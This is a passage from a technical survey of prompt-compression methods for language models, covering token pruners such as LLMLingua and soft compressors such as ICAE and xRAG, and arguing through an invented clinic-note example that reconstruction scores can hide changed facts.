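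Even a perfect version of the rule would, like reconstruction loss, ignore how much harm losing a word does. In the toy example, "not" scores 3 bits and "Sundays" scores 5, so the rule would delete "not" first, even though that can reverse the meaning. It also tends to delete function words such as "from" and "to", because grammar makes them easy to predict.

A second mention of a fact is usually safe to delete if the first one stays, but a single-pass scorer rates the second as predictable whether or not the first is kept. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is why their single-pass variant lost rare keywords that recur in a prompt. LLMLingua's repeated scoring helps only when the two mentions are in different segments, so it would not help with the clinic note, which is shorter than one segment.

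A repeated detail can be new information. Suppose the note went on, "On 10 May the clinic put her back on 40 mg." Because "40 mg" has already appeared twice, the model might well predict this 40, and deleting it would leave 15 as the last dose mentioned. *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from a problem about counting fruit. The source adds six ones to get 6, and LLMLingua shortens the sum to "1 + 1 = 6".

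### Scoring with and without the question

Surprisal alone doesn't tell a pruner what the user wants to know. Putting the question in front of the text and scoring as before makes this worse, because the question makes the relevant words easier to predict and so more likely to go. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, therefore score each token by how much its surprisal falls when the model has read the question $q$:

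$$s_i = \log \frac{p(x_i \mid q, x_{<i})}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})} = \log \frac{p(q \mid x_{\le i})}{p(q \mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $x_{\le i}$ also includes the token. The two forms are equal by Bayes' theorem. Both give the pointwise mutual information between the token and the question, which measures how much the token helps to predict the question.

The contrast is good at finding the right part of a text but is less likely to keep the detail the user needs, because a token can help answer the question without helping to predict it. Suppose the question is "What is Mrs Okafor's current dose?" Adding the question might lower the word "dose" from 3 bits to 0.5, for a score of 2.5. It might lower the answer, the number 15, only from 4 bits to 3.8, for a score of 0.2, because the question gives no hint of which number to expect.

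LongLLMLingua also ranks whole documents by how probable they make the question, and its performance depends mostly on this ranking. Jiang and colleagues tested it on questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. With that document in tenth place, GPT-3.5 scored 54.1% on the full prompt and 70.8% after LongLLMLingua halved the prompt. Going back to plain surprisal for the tokens lowered the score by 1.9 points, while ranking the documents without the question lowered it by 31.1. With prompts compressed by LLMLingua, GPT-3.5 scored 40.4%, below the 56.1% it reached with no documents.

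Pruning tokens also damages names. In one example, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" became "Wilhelmgen", and the reader model copied this into its answer. LongLLMLingua repairs such answers by matching the fragments to the original prompt, which must therefore be kept. This repair added between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

### Learning what to delete from GPT-4

Pan and colleagues object to scoring tokens by surprisal for two reasons. It was not designed to measure what a compressed prompt must keep, and the usual scoring model sees only the text before each token, although later text may show that the token matters. Their alternative, LLMLingua-2, trains a classifier to decide which words to keep.

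The training data came from MeetingBank, a dataset of city council meeting transcripts. The researchers split the transcripts into chunks of at most 512 tokens and told GPT-4 to shorten each chunk only by deleting words. They used chunks because GPT-4 cut too much from long transcripts, shortening them by 21× on average, compared with 2.6× for chunks. GPT-4 sometimes changed or reordered words anyway, so a program matched the words in each shortened version to words in the source and labelled those source words "preserve". The researchers discarded the 5% of examples with the most new words and the 10% with the worst matches.

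The classifier is a 355-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads text in both directions. It learns to predict the labels by minimizing cross-entropy. To compress a new prompt, it computes the probability of the label "preserve" for each word and keeps the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order, up to the target length.

The labels depend on the researchers' instruction to GPT-4, which was to shorten the text so that "you (GPT-4) can reconstruct it as close as possible to the original". LLMLingua-2 therefore still targets reconstruction, but it replaces a small model's surprisal scores with GPT-4's judgement. The researchers also told GPT-4 to remove only "unimportant words", so the labels also reflect what GPT-4 treated as important. It favoured nouns, adjectives and numerals. The analysis by part of speech doesn't show how often it kept the adverb "not".

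The paper shows the difference this makes with a worked solution that includes "Sam bought 12 boxes x $10 = $120 worth of highlighters." LLMLingua reduces this to "bought boxes x0 oflters", probably because the figures follow from the problem stated just above. LLMLingua-2 keeps the whole calculation, but it shortens another calculation, a sum of six ones, to "1 + 1 = 6".

On questions about other MeetingBank transcripts, with GPT-3.5 as the reader, the 2024 results were:

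| Compressor | Exact match (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Context | 66.3 | 1,222 |
| LLMLingua | 67.5 | 1,176 |
| GPT-4, with the labelling instruction | 84.9 | 1,221 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 86.9 | 970 |
| None | 87.8 | 3,003 |

The classifier was trained on the same kind of transcript, which surely helped. Its lead over LLMLingua was smaller on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, where it scored 39.1 and LLMLingua scored 34.6 at about 2,000 tokens. The score with full prompts was 44.0.

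Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4 restore some compressed transcripts and concluded that no essential information was missing, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. A speaker says that an energy programme operates in 28 counties and has completed over 29,000 projects, but in the restored version, "20 out of 28 counties" have completed 29,000 projects. The pruned text contains both numbers but not the words that relate them.

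### Attention, new scores and longer answers

Surprisal pruners are still a standard baseline. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, from September 2026, describes Selective Context and LLMLingua as the state of the art for compression ratio at a fixed quality. Later methods have mostly tried to correct the surprisal score.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much attention each token receives from later tokens. Across 200 sequences, this attention had almost no correlation with surprisal (0.095), so deleting low-surprisal tokens may remove many that the model relies on. Removing heavily attended tokens harmed answers more than removing random tokens, even when 90% of the text remained.

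The pruner DAC scores each token by a weighted sum of surprisal and attention. It deletes tokens in up to 15 stages and recomputes the surprisals at each stage, because a token often becomes much harder to predict once the token before it is deleted. For the same reason, it avoids deleting neighbouring tokens in the same stage. On questions about single documents, with half the tokens kept, DAC scored 32.8. It scored 28.2 without the attention term and 29.8 without recomputing the surprisals.

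Using attention lets later text influence which tokens are deleted, which surprisal cannot do. But it can favor early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. With prompts compressed to half their length and Qwen2-7B as the reader, DAC averaged 37.8 on LongBench, ahead of LLMLingua-2 (36.4) and LLMLingua (33.7) but still far below the full prompt (46.9).

The ranking of the older methods also changed with the task. At half length, LLMLingua scored 72.9 on GSM8K and LLMLingua-2 scored 67.9, and on a set of harder reasoning puzzles they scored 55.0 and 47.7. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on one kind of text limits LLMLingua-2 on other kinds. At one fifth of the length, though, LLMLingua-2 scored slightly higher than LLMLingua on GSM8K.

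Pruning a prompt can also change how much the model reading it writes. The 2023 papers on Selective Context and LLMLingua both reported shorter outputs. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote more after compression and Claude 3 Haiku wrote less, whatever the method, including random deletion.

The effect of cutting a prompt also depends on the benchmark. In *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson (2026) kept only the first 30% of each prompt's words and measured the length of DeepSeek's answers. The answers grew 56-fold on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, 11-fold on GSM8K and 5-fold on HumanEval, another programming test. An MBPP prompt opens with a stock phrase and states the task in the middle, so DeepSeek received little more than "Write a Python function to solve". HumanEval prompts begin with the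 function's name and inputs, which survived the cut. Johnson's figures put the cost of a generated token at about three times that of an input token, so answers this long cost far more than the shorter prompts save.

Simple truncation is the worst case for prompts like those in MBPP. A surprisal pruner might well delete the formulaic wording and keep the task, but Johnson didn't test one.

### Replacing repetition without deleting it

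Repeated text can also be shortened without loss. *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (Harvill, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaces each repeated sequence with a single new token and puts a dictionary of these meta-tokens at the start of the prompt. A sequence of $N$ tokens that occurs $K$ times takes $NK$ tokens before replacement and $1 + N + K$ after, counting the dictionary entry. If "40 mg" is two tokens, replacing it saves space only if it occurs at least four times.

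The method shortened the inputs for two tasks by 27% and 18% on average. In the first, a small Qwen model had to list the children of a node in a tree written as indented text, where deleting a few spaces can change the answer. The model scored 99.8% on the original text, 98.3% with meta-tokens, and 36.6% after LLMLingua-2 had deleted the same share of the tokens.

A 27% reduction is a compression ratio of only 1.4×, and ordinary prose contains less repetition than code. The model reading the compressed text also needs new vocabulary and fine-tuning to use the dictionary, so the method doesn't work with a model that accepts only text.

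## Training soft tokens to reproduce the text

An autoencoder directly minimizes the reconstruction loss, which token pruners only approximate and can lower only by choosing which words to delete. Its encoder turns a text into a few vectors, its decoder reconstructs the text from those vectors, and training adjusts the encoder to improve the copy. In 2023, Ge and colleagues introduced the In-context Autoencoder (ICAE), which builds the encoder and decoder from the same language model. Many later soft compressors follow its design.

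### Memory tokens, an adapted encoder and a frozen reader

ICAE appends 128 memory tokens to a text of up to 512 tokens. Memory tokens are new vocabulary entries with learned embeddings, and they can attend to the whole text because they come last. The encoder is an ordinary language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that adds about 1% to the model's size. Its final-layer outputs at the 128 memory positions are the compressed text. The reader is the same language model without the adapter, and it takes these 128 vectors in place of word embeddings. Its weights stay frozen, so it works as before on other inputs.

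Pretraining uses two tasks. In one, the reader reproduces the text from the vectors and a marker that signals the task, which gives the reconstruction loss. In the other, it predicts the words that came next in the source, which gives the continuation loss. The error signal passes back through the frozen reader but changes only the adapter and the new embeddings. Ge and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the two losses and got the best results with roughly equal weights.

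Users rarely want a model to recite a text, so a second stage, instruction tuning, trains the encoder to minimize the loss on responses to prompts about a text. Each of the 240,000 examples contains a text, a prompt and a response. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and responses.

GPT-4 also compared answers from different versions of ICAE, and rated the pretrained version's answers better in 60.4% of cases and those of a version without pretraining better in 9.5%. The choice of pretraining loss mattered much less. Using both losses beat reconstruction alone by 36.4% to 28.5% and continuation alone by 35.1% to 24.9%, with ties in the other cases.

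### Mutual information and equal weights

One argument for reconstruction is that it maximizes the mutual information between the text and the memory. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Latent Context Compilation*, assert this without deriving it. A short derivation gives a slightly weaker result. Write $X$ for the text, $Z$ for the memory and $L$ for the average reconstruction loss. The reader's probabilities $p(x \mid z)$ only approximate the true distribution of texts given the memory, $p^*(x \mid z)$, so

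$$L = H(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\, D\big(p^*(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z)\big) \;\ge\; H(X \mid Z)$$

and therefore

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(X) - L.$$

The encoder can't change $H(X)$, the entropy of the texts, so reducing the loss by one bit raises this lower bound on the mutual information by one bit.

The difference between the bound and the mutual information matters for vectors of real numbers. Even an untrained encoder will almost certainly give two different texts different vectors, so in principle the vector identifies the text, and the mutual information is as high as it can be before training starts. Training increases how much of that information this particular reader can extract.

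The bound also doesn't depend on what the information is for, because the loss weights every token equally. In the pruning example, the clinic note's line about parking has an invented surprisal of 25 bits, and the sentence about side effects has 20. An ideal encoder needs one bit of storage for each bit of surprisal it removes, so when space is short, storing the side effects reduces the loss no more per bit than storing the parking line.

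### Ordinary text and random text

With the original 7-billion-parameter Llama as the model, ICAE restored texts of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. At 500 tokens, or about 4× compression, the median BLEU score was still above 98 out of 100. A stricter measure, the share of the text that comes before the first mistake, had a median of nearly 0.6. Recovery became much worse with 64 or 32 memory tokens. (A high BLEU score can also hide a changed fact, since one wrong number hardly lowers it.)

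Ge and colleagues then tried texts that no language model could predict. ICAE scored a BLEU of 99.3 on 512 tokens of normal text. It scored 3.5 on "patterned random" text, made by replacing each token of a normal text with the next one in the vocabulary list, and 0.2 on completely random text.

Much of this gap arises because the reader can partly predict ordinary text without the memory. Llama assigns such text a surprisal of about 3.2 bits per token once it has some context, so the memory has to supply only about 1,600 bits for 512 tokens. If the random tokens were drawn uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, each has a surprisal of about 15 bits, and the whole text about 7,700. The loss that Ge and colleagues report for random text, 4.55 nats per token, means that about 3,400 of those bits were missing. On these assumptions, the memory supplied about 4,300 bits, far more than ordinary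 text needs, but the reader still couldn't reproduce the random text.

ICAE's mistakes on ordinary text also suggest that the reader guesses some of what it restores. It restored "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves", the kind of error a person makes when reciting from memory. The loss was lower with a better reader, falling from 0.017 for the first 7-billion-parameter Llama to 0.004 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The details the reader can't guess, such as Mrs Okafor's new dose, should therefore depend most on the memory.

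The encoder may have done poorly on shuffled vocabulary partly because it had trained only on normal text. ICAE's results don't show whether the limit lies in the vectors or in the encoder.

### Stored keys and values

*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) keeps ICAE's adapted encoder and frozen reader but pretrains on reconstruction alone. Its encoder gives the reader each memory token's keys and values from every layer, which hold far more numbers than the single final-layer vector per token that ICAE uses. The name refers to compressing up to 500 tokens into one.

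The training texts were abstracts of scientific papers. For testing, the researchers used abstracts published after the end of the training data of the reader, Llama 3 8B, so that it couldn't have memorized them. The BLEU scores of the restored abstracts were:

| Length of abstract | 500xCompressor, 16 memory tokens | ICAE, 16 memory tokens | 500xCompressor, 1 memory token | ICAE, 1 memory token |
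|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 99.5 | 81.9 | 49.8 | 24.2 |
| 288 tokens | 80.9 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 10.4 |
| 480 tokens | 32.2 | 29.6 | 18.8 | 11.7 |

Keys and values clearly help, but at a compression ratio near 500× the model reproduces very little of the wording. The method also depends on predictable text. When the researchers replaced every token with the next one in the vocabulary, as Ge and colleagues had done, BLEU for 96 tokens fell from 99.5 to 11.8.

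After instruction tuning, accuracy on questions about the abstracts fell as the copies got worse. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 55.8 with the full text, 41.1 with 16 memory tokens and 29.8 with one. But on five datasets from other fields, it was 42.7 with 16 tokens and 42.3 with one, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it rose from 43.8 with 16 tokens to 54.6 with one. One memory token can't plausibly hold more of a passage than 16, so the reader was probably answering many of these questions from its own knowledge. The comparison doesn't include a reader that sees only the question, which would have shown whether this was the case.

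### How much one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) removed the trained encoder to find out what vectors can hold without its limits. They placed a single vector in front of a frozen reader and adjusted it by gradient descent until the reader predicted one particular text, then repeated this with a new vector for each text. This takes far too much computation for everyday use, but it gives a lower bound on how much a vector can hold.

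With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, one vector was enough for 512 tokens, a length for which ICAE used 128 vectors with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution separately from the reader's. Their information gain is the total surprisal of the text without the vector minus its total surprisal with the vector:

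$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+mem}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about 4,870 bits on books, 4,770 bits on fan fiction published after the model's release, and 4,540 bits on strings of random dictionary words. The vector held nearly the same amount of information in each case. The longest random string that fitted was only 792 tokens, while ordinary text could be twice as long because the model could predict more of it without the vector.

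The vector can store a whole text if the text's total surprisal is below the model's limit. Above that limit, the vector removes a roughly constant number of bits and leaves the rest. The clinic note in the invented example has about 129 bits, so a vector with Llama 3.1 8B's capacity could hold more than 30 such notes, including the parking details.

Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens with Llama 3.2 1B. ICAE's failure on 512 random tokens therefore looks like a limit of its trained encoder rather than of its 128 vectors. The models and the kinds of random text differ, but the gap is very large. Even these optimized vectors use little of their nominal space. A Llama 3.2 1B vector has 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, but the measured gain was about 2,120 bits.

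### Vectors that copy well and do harm

The 99% accuracy in these tests was measured with teacher forcing, in which the reader sees the correct earlier words at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) also tested reconstruction without that help. Three Llama models that had reached 99% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced less than 1% of the text on their own. The few errors under teacher forcing were concentrated in the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the reader continued a different text.

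Tarasov and colleagues then extended the target text one token at a time, adding a token only after the model had reproduced the current text perfectly. One vector for Llama 3.1 8B still held 1,438 tokens on average, which confirms the large capacity.

Their next experiment is stronger evidence against reconstruction as a goal. They took questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, and optimized a vector to reproduce each passage. They then put the vector in front of the passage, so the model still had the full text. Llama's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same position barely reduced accuracy.

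Blocking attention to the vector in the first few layers restored HellaSwag accuracy but removed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Attention to the vector in these layers seems to make the model recite the text, which interferes with using it in other ways. A trained encoder need not produce such vectors, especially after instruction tuning, but the reconstruction loss alone does nothing to prevent them.

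### The case against reconstruction

*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should leave out reconstruction. Its method, Semantic-Anchor Compression (SAC), divides the text into equal chunks and marks the middle token of each with a learned embedding. These tokens serve as anchors, so SAC adds no memory tokens. The encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, so an anchor can collect information from the whole text, and the reader receives the anchors' keys and values. Pretraining uses only the continuation loss and is followed by training on questions.

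Their first argument is that a small memory trained to reproduce the whole text must use space for tokens that are hard to store and of no use later, which leaves less for the ones that matter. In the clinic note, the parking line takes up space that could have held the dose.

The second argument is about gradients, the directions in which each loss would change the encoder's weights. The gradients of the reconstruction and continuation losses pointed the same way early in training, but their cosine similarity soon fell to about zero, meaning they were nearly orthogonal. Liu and colleagues conclude that reconstruction interferes with the continuation loss, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. Opposed losses would have gradients with negative similarity, while a small step along an orthogonal gradient leaves the other loss almost unchanged. In a model with millions of trainable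 weights, even two batches of the same task can have nearly orthogonal gradients.

The ablation is better evidence. Liu and colleagues pretrained SAC and 500xCompressor with different losses on Llama 3.2 1B, then trained every version on the same question-answering data. These are the average F1 scores on six datasets of the kinds used in training, for which a reader with the full text scored 71.5:

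| Compressor and pretraining loss | 5× | 15× | 51× |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuation only | 63.63 | 54.95 | 46.37 |
| SAC, both | 62.04 | 51.73 | 44.69 |
| SAC, reconstruction only | 56.55 | 49.93 | 43.95 |
| 500xCompressor, continuation only | 53.23 | 49.76 | 44.46 |
| 500xCompressor, both | 55.26 | 49.35 | 43.19 |

For SAC, adding reconstruction to the training lowered the question-answering score at every compression ratio, and training on reconstruction alone lowered it further. The reconstruction-only version was the best of the three at copying text, with a BLEU of 99.94.

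Adding reconstruction training raised 500xCompressor's score by 2 points at 5×, lowered it slightly at 15×, and lowered it by 1.3 points at 51×. That pattern fits the capacity argument, since copying everything should lower the score more as compression increases. SAC's own results fit it less well, because adding reconstruction lowered the score by about 1.6 points at 5×, 3.2 at 15× and 1.7 at 51×.

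Ge and colleagues had found that using both losses worked better than using either alone, so the effect depends on the rest of the design. It may also depend on the amount of training. Liu and colleagues pretrained each compressor on about 320,000 examples, compared with about 51 million for the original ICAE. Their ICAE restored text with a BLEU of only 12.

### Questions that nobody has asked yet

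The usual reply is that a compressor that can't see the question can't tell which tokens are useless. The parking line is useless unless someone asks about a Sunday visit. Keeping the entire text is therefore safest if the memory has room for it. Otherwise some of the text must be lost, and as the three-fact example showed, the reconstruction loss doesn't account for what people will ask or how serious an error would be.

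Two systems from 2026 rely on reconstruction for this reason. Latent Context Compilation trains an adapter for each document, uses it to produce a small set of keys and values, and then discards the adapter. Training combines two tasks. In one, the model repeats the document. In the other, it answers general questions unrelated to the document, and the loss is the divergence from its answers with the full document present. Li and colleagues argue that unrelated questions alone put too little pressure on the model to keep fine detail, and that repeating the document adds this pressure.

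They tested Llama 3.1 8B at 16× compression on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 5. Training on the repetition task alone gave a score of 0.0, below the 0.3 for a model that wasn't given the passage. The model could recite but no longer followed instructions, much like Tarasov and colleagues' readers on MMLU. Adding more repetition examples lowered the score from 3.29 to 2.78 when the training data included 2,000 unrelated questions, but raised it to 3.53 when the data included 8,000.

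In this system, reconstruction training was useful only alongside enough training of another kind. The evidence is limited because the researchers drew just five passages from each dataset. The model given the full passage scored 2.89 on CoQA, lower than several of the compressed versions, which also suggests that the scores are noisy.

*LatComm* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) passes a document from one language model to another as a fixed-size packet of vectors. The compressor is trained only to reconstruct text, using two million passages, and is then frozen. Later training on questions changes only the parts that help the second model read the packet. Lin and colleagues argue that having to predict every token makes the packet keep information that different questions may need. Freezing the compressor also keeps packets stored before the training on questions valid after it.

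They don't compare this with a compressor that skipped the reconstruction stage, so the argument is untested in their system. They did vary the size of the packet. Going from 8 to 64 vectors per layer raised copying accuracy from 61.3% to 71.5%, while average accuracy on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions went from 65.8% to 65.0%. Doubling the length of each vector from 256 to 512 numbers raised copying accuracy from 68.5% to 79.0% and multiple-choice accuracy from 65.4% to 66.9%. The multiple-choice scores depend only weakly on what the packet holds, since a system trained with the same packet for every document scored 60.3%.

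Liu and colleagues' ablation comes closest to testing whether reconstruction protects against unforeseen questions, because it included six datasets unlike those used in training. Reconstruction didn't help SAC on these datasets. At 15× compression, F1 was 39.3 with continuation alone and 37.2 with both losses. Adding reconstruction helped 500xCompressor at all three ratios, but never by more than 0.4 points. Most of these datasets still ask for short answers about a passage, as the training data did. They therefore barely test requests for an exact quotation or for a number that seemed unimportant when the text was compressed, where a full copy should be most useful.

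## Good reconstruction scores with changed facts

Reconstruction loss is summed over all the tokens in a text, so it can improve even when the prediction of one decisive token gets worse. Suppose two compressors each store the clinic note. With the first, the reader gives each of the 35 words a probability of 0.87, or 0.2 bits of surprisal, and restores the note correctly. With the second, it gives 34 of the words a probability of 0.97, or 0.05 bits each. For the new dose, however, it gives the correct 15 a probability of 0.2, or 2.3 bits, and the more common 20 a probability of 0.6. Small gains on the other words outweigh the loss on the dose, so the total falls from 7 bits to 4, even though the restored note puts Mrs Okafor on 20 mg.

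Per-token accuracy has the same weakness. In tests by Tarasov and colleagues, a few early errors were enough to ruin a copy despite 99% accuracy.

### Larger compressors, less faithful copies

*When Less is More* (2026) tests whether compressors with good reconstruction scores also preserve facts. The researchers trained five Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four Llama 3.2 models (1 to 90 billion) as compressors. They trained each model at 4×, 16× and 64× compression, turning 256 tokens of web text into 64, 16 or 4 vectors for a frozen Llama reader with 8 billion parameters. As with ICAE, the training loss combined reconstruction and continuation.

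The reader then restored test passages from the vectors, and the researchers scored answers to two sets of questions. The first set tests for knowledge overwriting, in which a model's prior knowledge replaces a fact in the source. The passages for this set contradict well-known facts, for example by saying that Einstein was born in France, and an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the passage. The second set tests for semantic drift, in which the restored text stays on topic but changes a relation, such as who called whom or what an exception applies to. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 20 of these questions for each passage, nearly 21,000 in all.

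For the Llama compressors at 16×, the results were:

| Parameters | BLEU | Accuracy, overwriting questions | Accuracy, drift questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 11 billion | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90 billion | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

As the parameter count rose from 3 to 90 billion, the copies came slightly closer to the original wording, but accuracy fell by 17 and 23 points. The researchers call this the Size-Fidelity Paradox. With Qwen at 16× compression, BLEU was almost the same at 4 and 32 billion parameters (0.86 and 0.85), but overwriting accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.67 and drift accuracy from 0.83 to 0.66.

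Small compressors lose facts too. At 4× compression, the smallest Qwen compressor had a nearly perfect BLEU of 0.95. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, answering from its restored texts gave an F1 score of 24.1, compared with 33.3 for the original texts and 9.1 for no text. The 32-billion-parameter compressor had a higher BLEU of 0.97 but a lower F1 score of 14.6.

### Rank and entropy

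The researchers looked for an explanation in the compressed vectors. For overwriting, they measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. If $\sigma_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$ (a singular value of the matrix of memory vectors), then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

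If variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the rank is $k$. The rank rose with compressor size, from 975 for the smallest Llama compressor to 1,194 for the largest. Within a single model, the rank rose and then fell during training. After the peak, a higher rank was associated with lower accuracy on the overwriting questions. The researchers interpret this to mean that a broader memory preserves the general meaning but keeps plausible alternatives close to the fact in the source.

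They tested this by removing the weakest directions from the vectors of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen compressor. A mild cut raised accuracy from 0.893 to 0.910 on one overwriting dataset and from 0.729 to 0.745 on one drift dataset, while deeper cuts lowered both. The mild cut closed about a third of the gap to the 4-billion-parameter compressor on overwriting and a sixth on drift, so surplus directions seem to explain only part of the gap. Rank is also a poor predictor of accuracy across model families. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen and the 11-billion-parameter Llama have nearly the same rank (1,134 and 1,149), but their overwriting accuracy at 16× compression was 0.81 and 0.70.

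To study drift, the researchers measured conditional entropy, the reader's average uncertainty about the next token given the memory and the correct earlier tokens. Conditional entropy was higher with the larger compressors than with the mid-sized ones, and higher entropy was associated with lower drift accuracy. This is consistent with a memory that doesn't determine which of several versions of a sentence is correct.

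It is harder to reconcile with another finding, that larger compressors reached a lower training loss. A well-calibrated reader's average entropy equals its average surprisal at the correct token, so entropy and reconstruction loss should fall together. Perhaps the larger compressors mainly reduced the continuation part of the loss, or the reader was overconfident with the smaller ones.

### Other reasons why large compressors might do worse

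A large compressor might produce vectors that a smaller reader can't interpret. To test this, the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor with a reader of the same size. At 16×, this pair had a higher BLEU than a 4-billion-parameter compressor and reader (0.86 against 0.79), but it scored lower on all four sets of questions, for example 0.74 against 0.81 on one overwriting dataset and 0.55 against 0.63 on one drift dataset. A size mismatch therefore can't explain the whole decline in the Qwen family. The researchers didn't run this test on the 90-billion-parameter Llama compressor.

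The compressor and reader can also differ in their earlier training. *Data Distribution Matters* reports a BLEU of 80.0 when both were the same small general-purpose Qwen model. BLEU fell to 64.6 when the compressor was a version trained for code, and to 72.3 when the reader was. *When Less is More* paired every Qwen compressor with a Llama reader in its main experiment, which may have lowered all the scores. That mismatch doesn't explain why the large Qwen compressor still did worse with a Qwen reader.

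The remaining checks cover only smaller models. After training on scientific text, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen compressor again did worse than the 4-billion one on every set of questions, though better than the smallest. The researchers also varied the weights of the two training losses, but only for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter compressors, which are below the sizes where accuracy falls. A larger compressor may need different weights or a lower learning rate, but all nine compressors used the same learning rate.

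The 11- and 90-billion-parameter Llama models were built for images as well as text, and the researchers removed their image encoders before training. The decline in the Llama family starts with the switch to these models, so it also may not be due to size alone. The Qwen family has no such switch, so its decline is better evidence about the effect of size, but most of that decline comes from a single model.

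The researchers discarded questions on which all five Qwen compressors did well, which probably exaggerated all the differences without obviously favouring small models. There is strong evidence that BLEU can miss large losses of fidelity, but weaker evidence that model size itself causes those losses.

### One vector for a whole passage

*xRAG* (2024) introduces a much more extreme soft compressor for systems that search a collection of documents. These systems already store an embedding of each passage for search. A small trained network converts this embedding into one vector, which replaces a passage of about 180 tokens in the language model's input. The language model and the embedding model stay frozen. The network is first trained so that the language model can restate the passage from the vector. It is then trained so that the language model gives the correct answers and imitates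 its own output when given the full text.

With Mistral 7B as the reader, xRAG averaged 42.5 on six tasks, compared with 43.6 with full passages and 36.5 with no passages. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested xRAG and the surprisal pruner LLMLingua on harder tasks, also with Mistral 7B. They measured task scores separately from grounding, the share of claims in a response that the source supports. They used Claude 3 Haiku to extract and check the claims.

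| Task and measure | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| HotpotQA, grounding | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 | – |
| Summaries of scientific papers, BERTScore | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | – |
| Summaries of scientific papers, grounding | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.62 | – |
| GSM8K, exact match | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one document, both compressors did little better than providing no text. With xRAG, the summaries' BERTScore fell by only 0.03, but the share of their claims supported by the paper fell from 97% to 39%. A summary can therefore resemble the reference in topic and style even when the paper doesn't support most of its claims.

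For GSM8K, the compressors shortened only the worked examples, and Mistral scored higher with no examples than with compressed ones. GPT-3.5 had kept nearly its full score with examples that LLMLingua compressed, so the harm depends on the model given the compressed examples as well as on the compressor.

### Names, dates and numbers

To find out what the xRAG vector holds, Łajewska and colleagues asked Mistral to restate passages from it. On passages from outside the training data, the restatements contained 28% of the original entities, such as names, dates and numbers. They kept 39% of places, the highest share of any entity type, but only 22% of dates. One restatement changed the date of a marriage from May 1983 to May 1985 and the husband's occupation from composer to lyricist. The average BERTScore was 0.66. Restatements varied widely with the wording of the request, so the vector may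 contain more than Mistral recovered. The researchers didn't run this test on LLMLingua, whose output is readable text.

The researchers suspected that xRAG lost detail because it was trained mostly on passages longer than a sentence. They retrained it on single sentences, then on passages with a separate vector for each sentence. With one vector per sentence, the share of entities preserved rose from 13% to 50%. On HotpotQA, when given only the relevant paragraphs, Mistral scored 0.462 with these vectors. With xRAG's original training, it had scored 0.375 using one vector for the whole text and 0.174 using one per sentence, so the extra vectors helped only after the new training.

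The improvement didn't carry over to longer inputs. With all ten HotpotQA paragraphs, the retrained version scored 0.145 using one vector per sentence, about half the 0.286 that the original version scored using a single vector. Preserving more entities was not enough when Mistral also had to find the relevant ones among many vectors.

### When a model should trust its own knowledge

*When Less is More* counts replacing a source fact with prior knowledge as an error, but *xRAG* presents something very similar as a strength. When the larger model, Mixtral, received full passages, it kept about 75% of the correct answers it had given without them, because some passages were irrelevant or misleading. With xRAG vectors, it kept about 85%. In one *xRAG* example, the passage is wrong and the model answers correctly from its own knowledge.

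That behaviour helps someone asking a trivia question, but not someone asking about the dose in a particular patient's note, because the note is the authority and a typical dose is irrelevant. A compressor's test score can't show which behaviour is right unless someone has decided whether to trust the source.

### Which measurements catch which errors

The table shows four altered versions of the clinic note, with BLEU calculated on the words alone. The last change is harmless.

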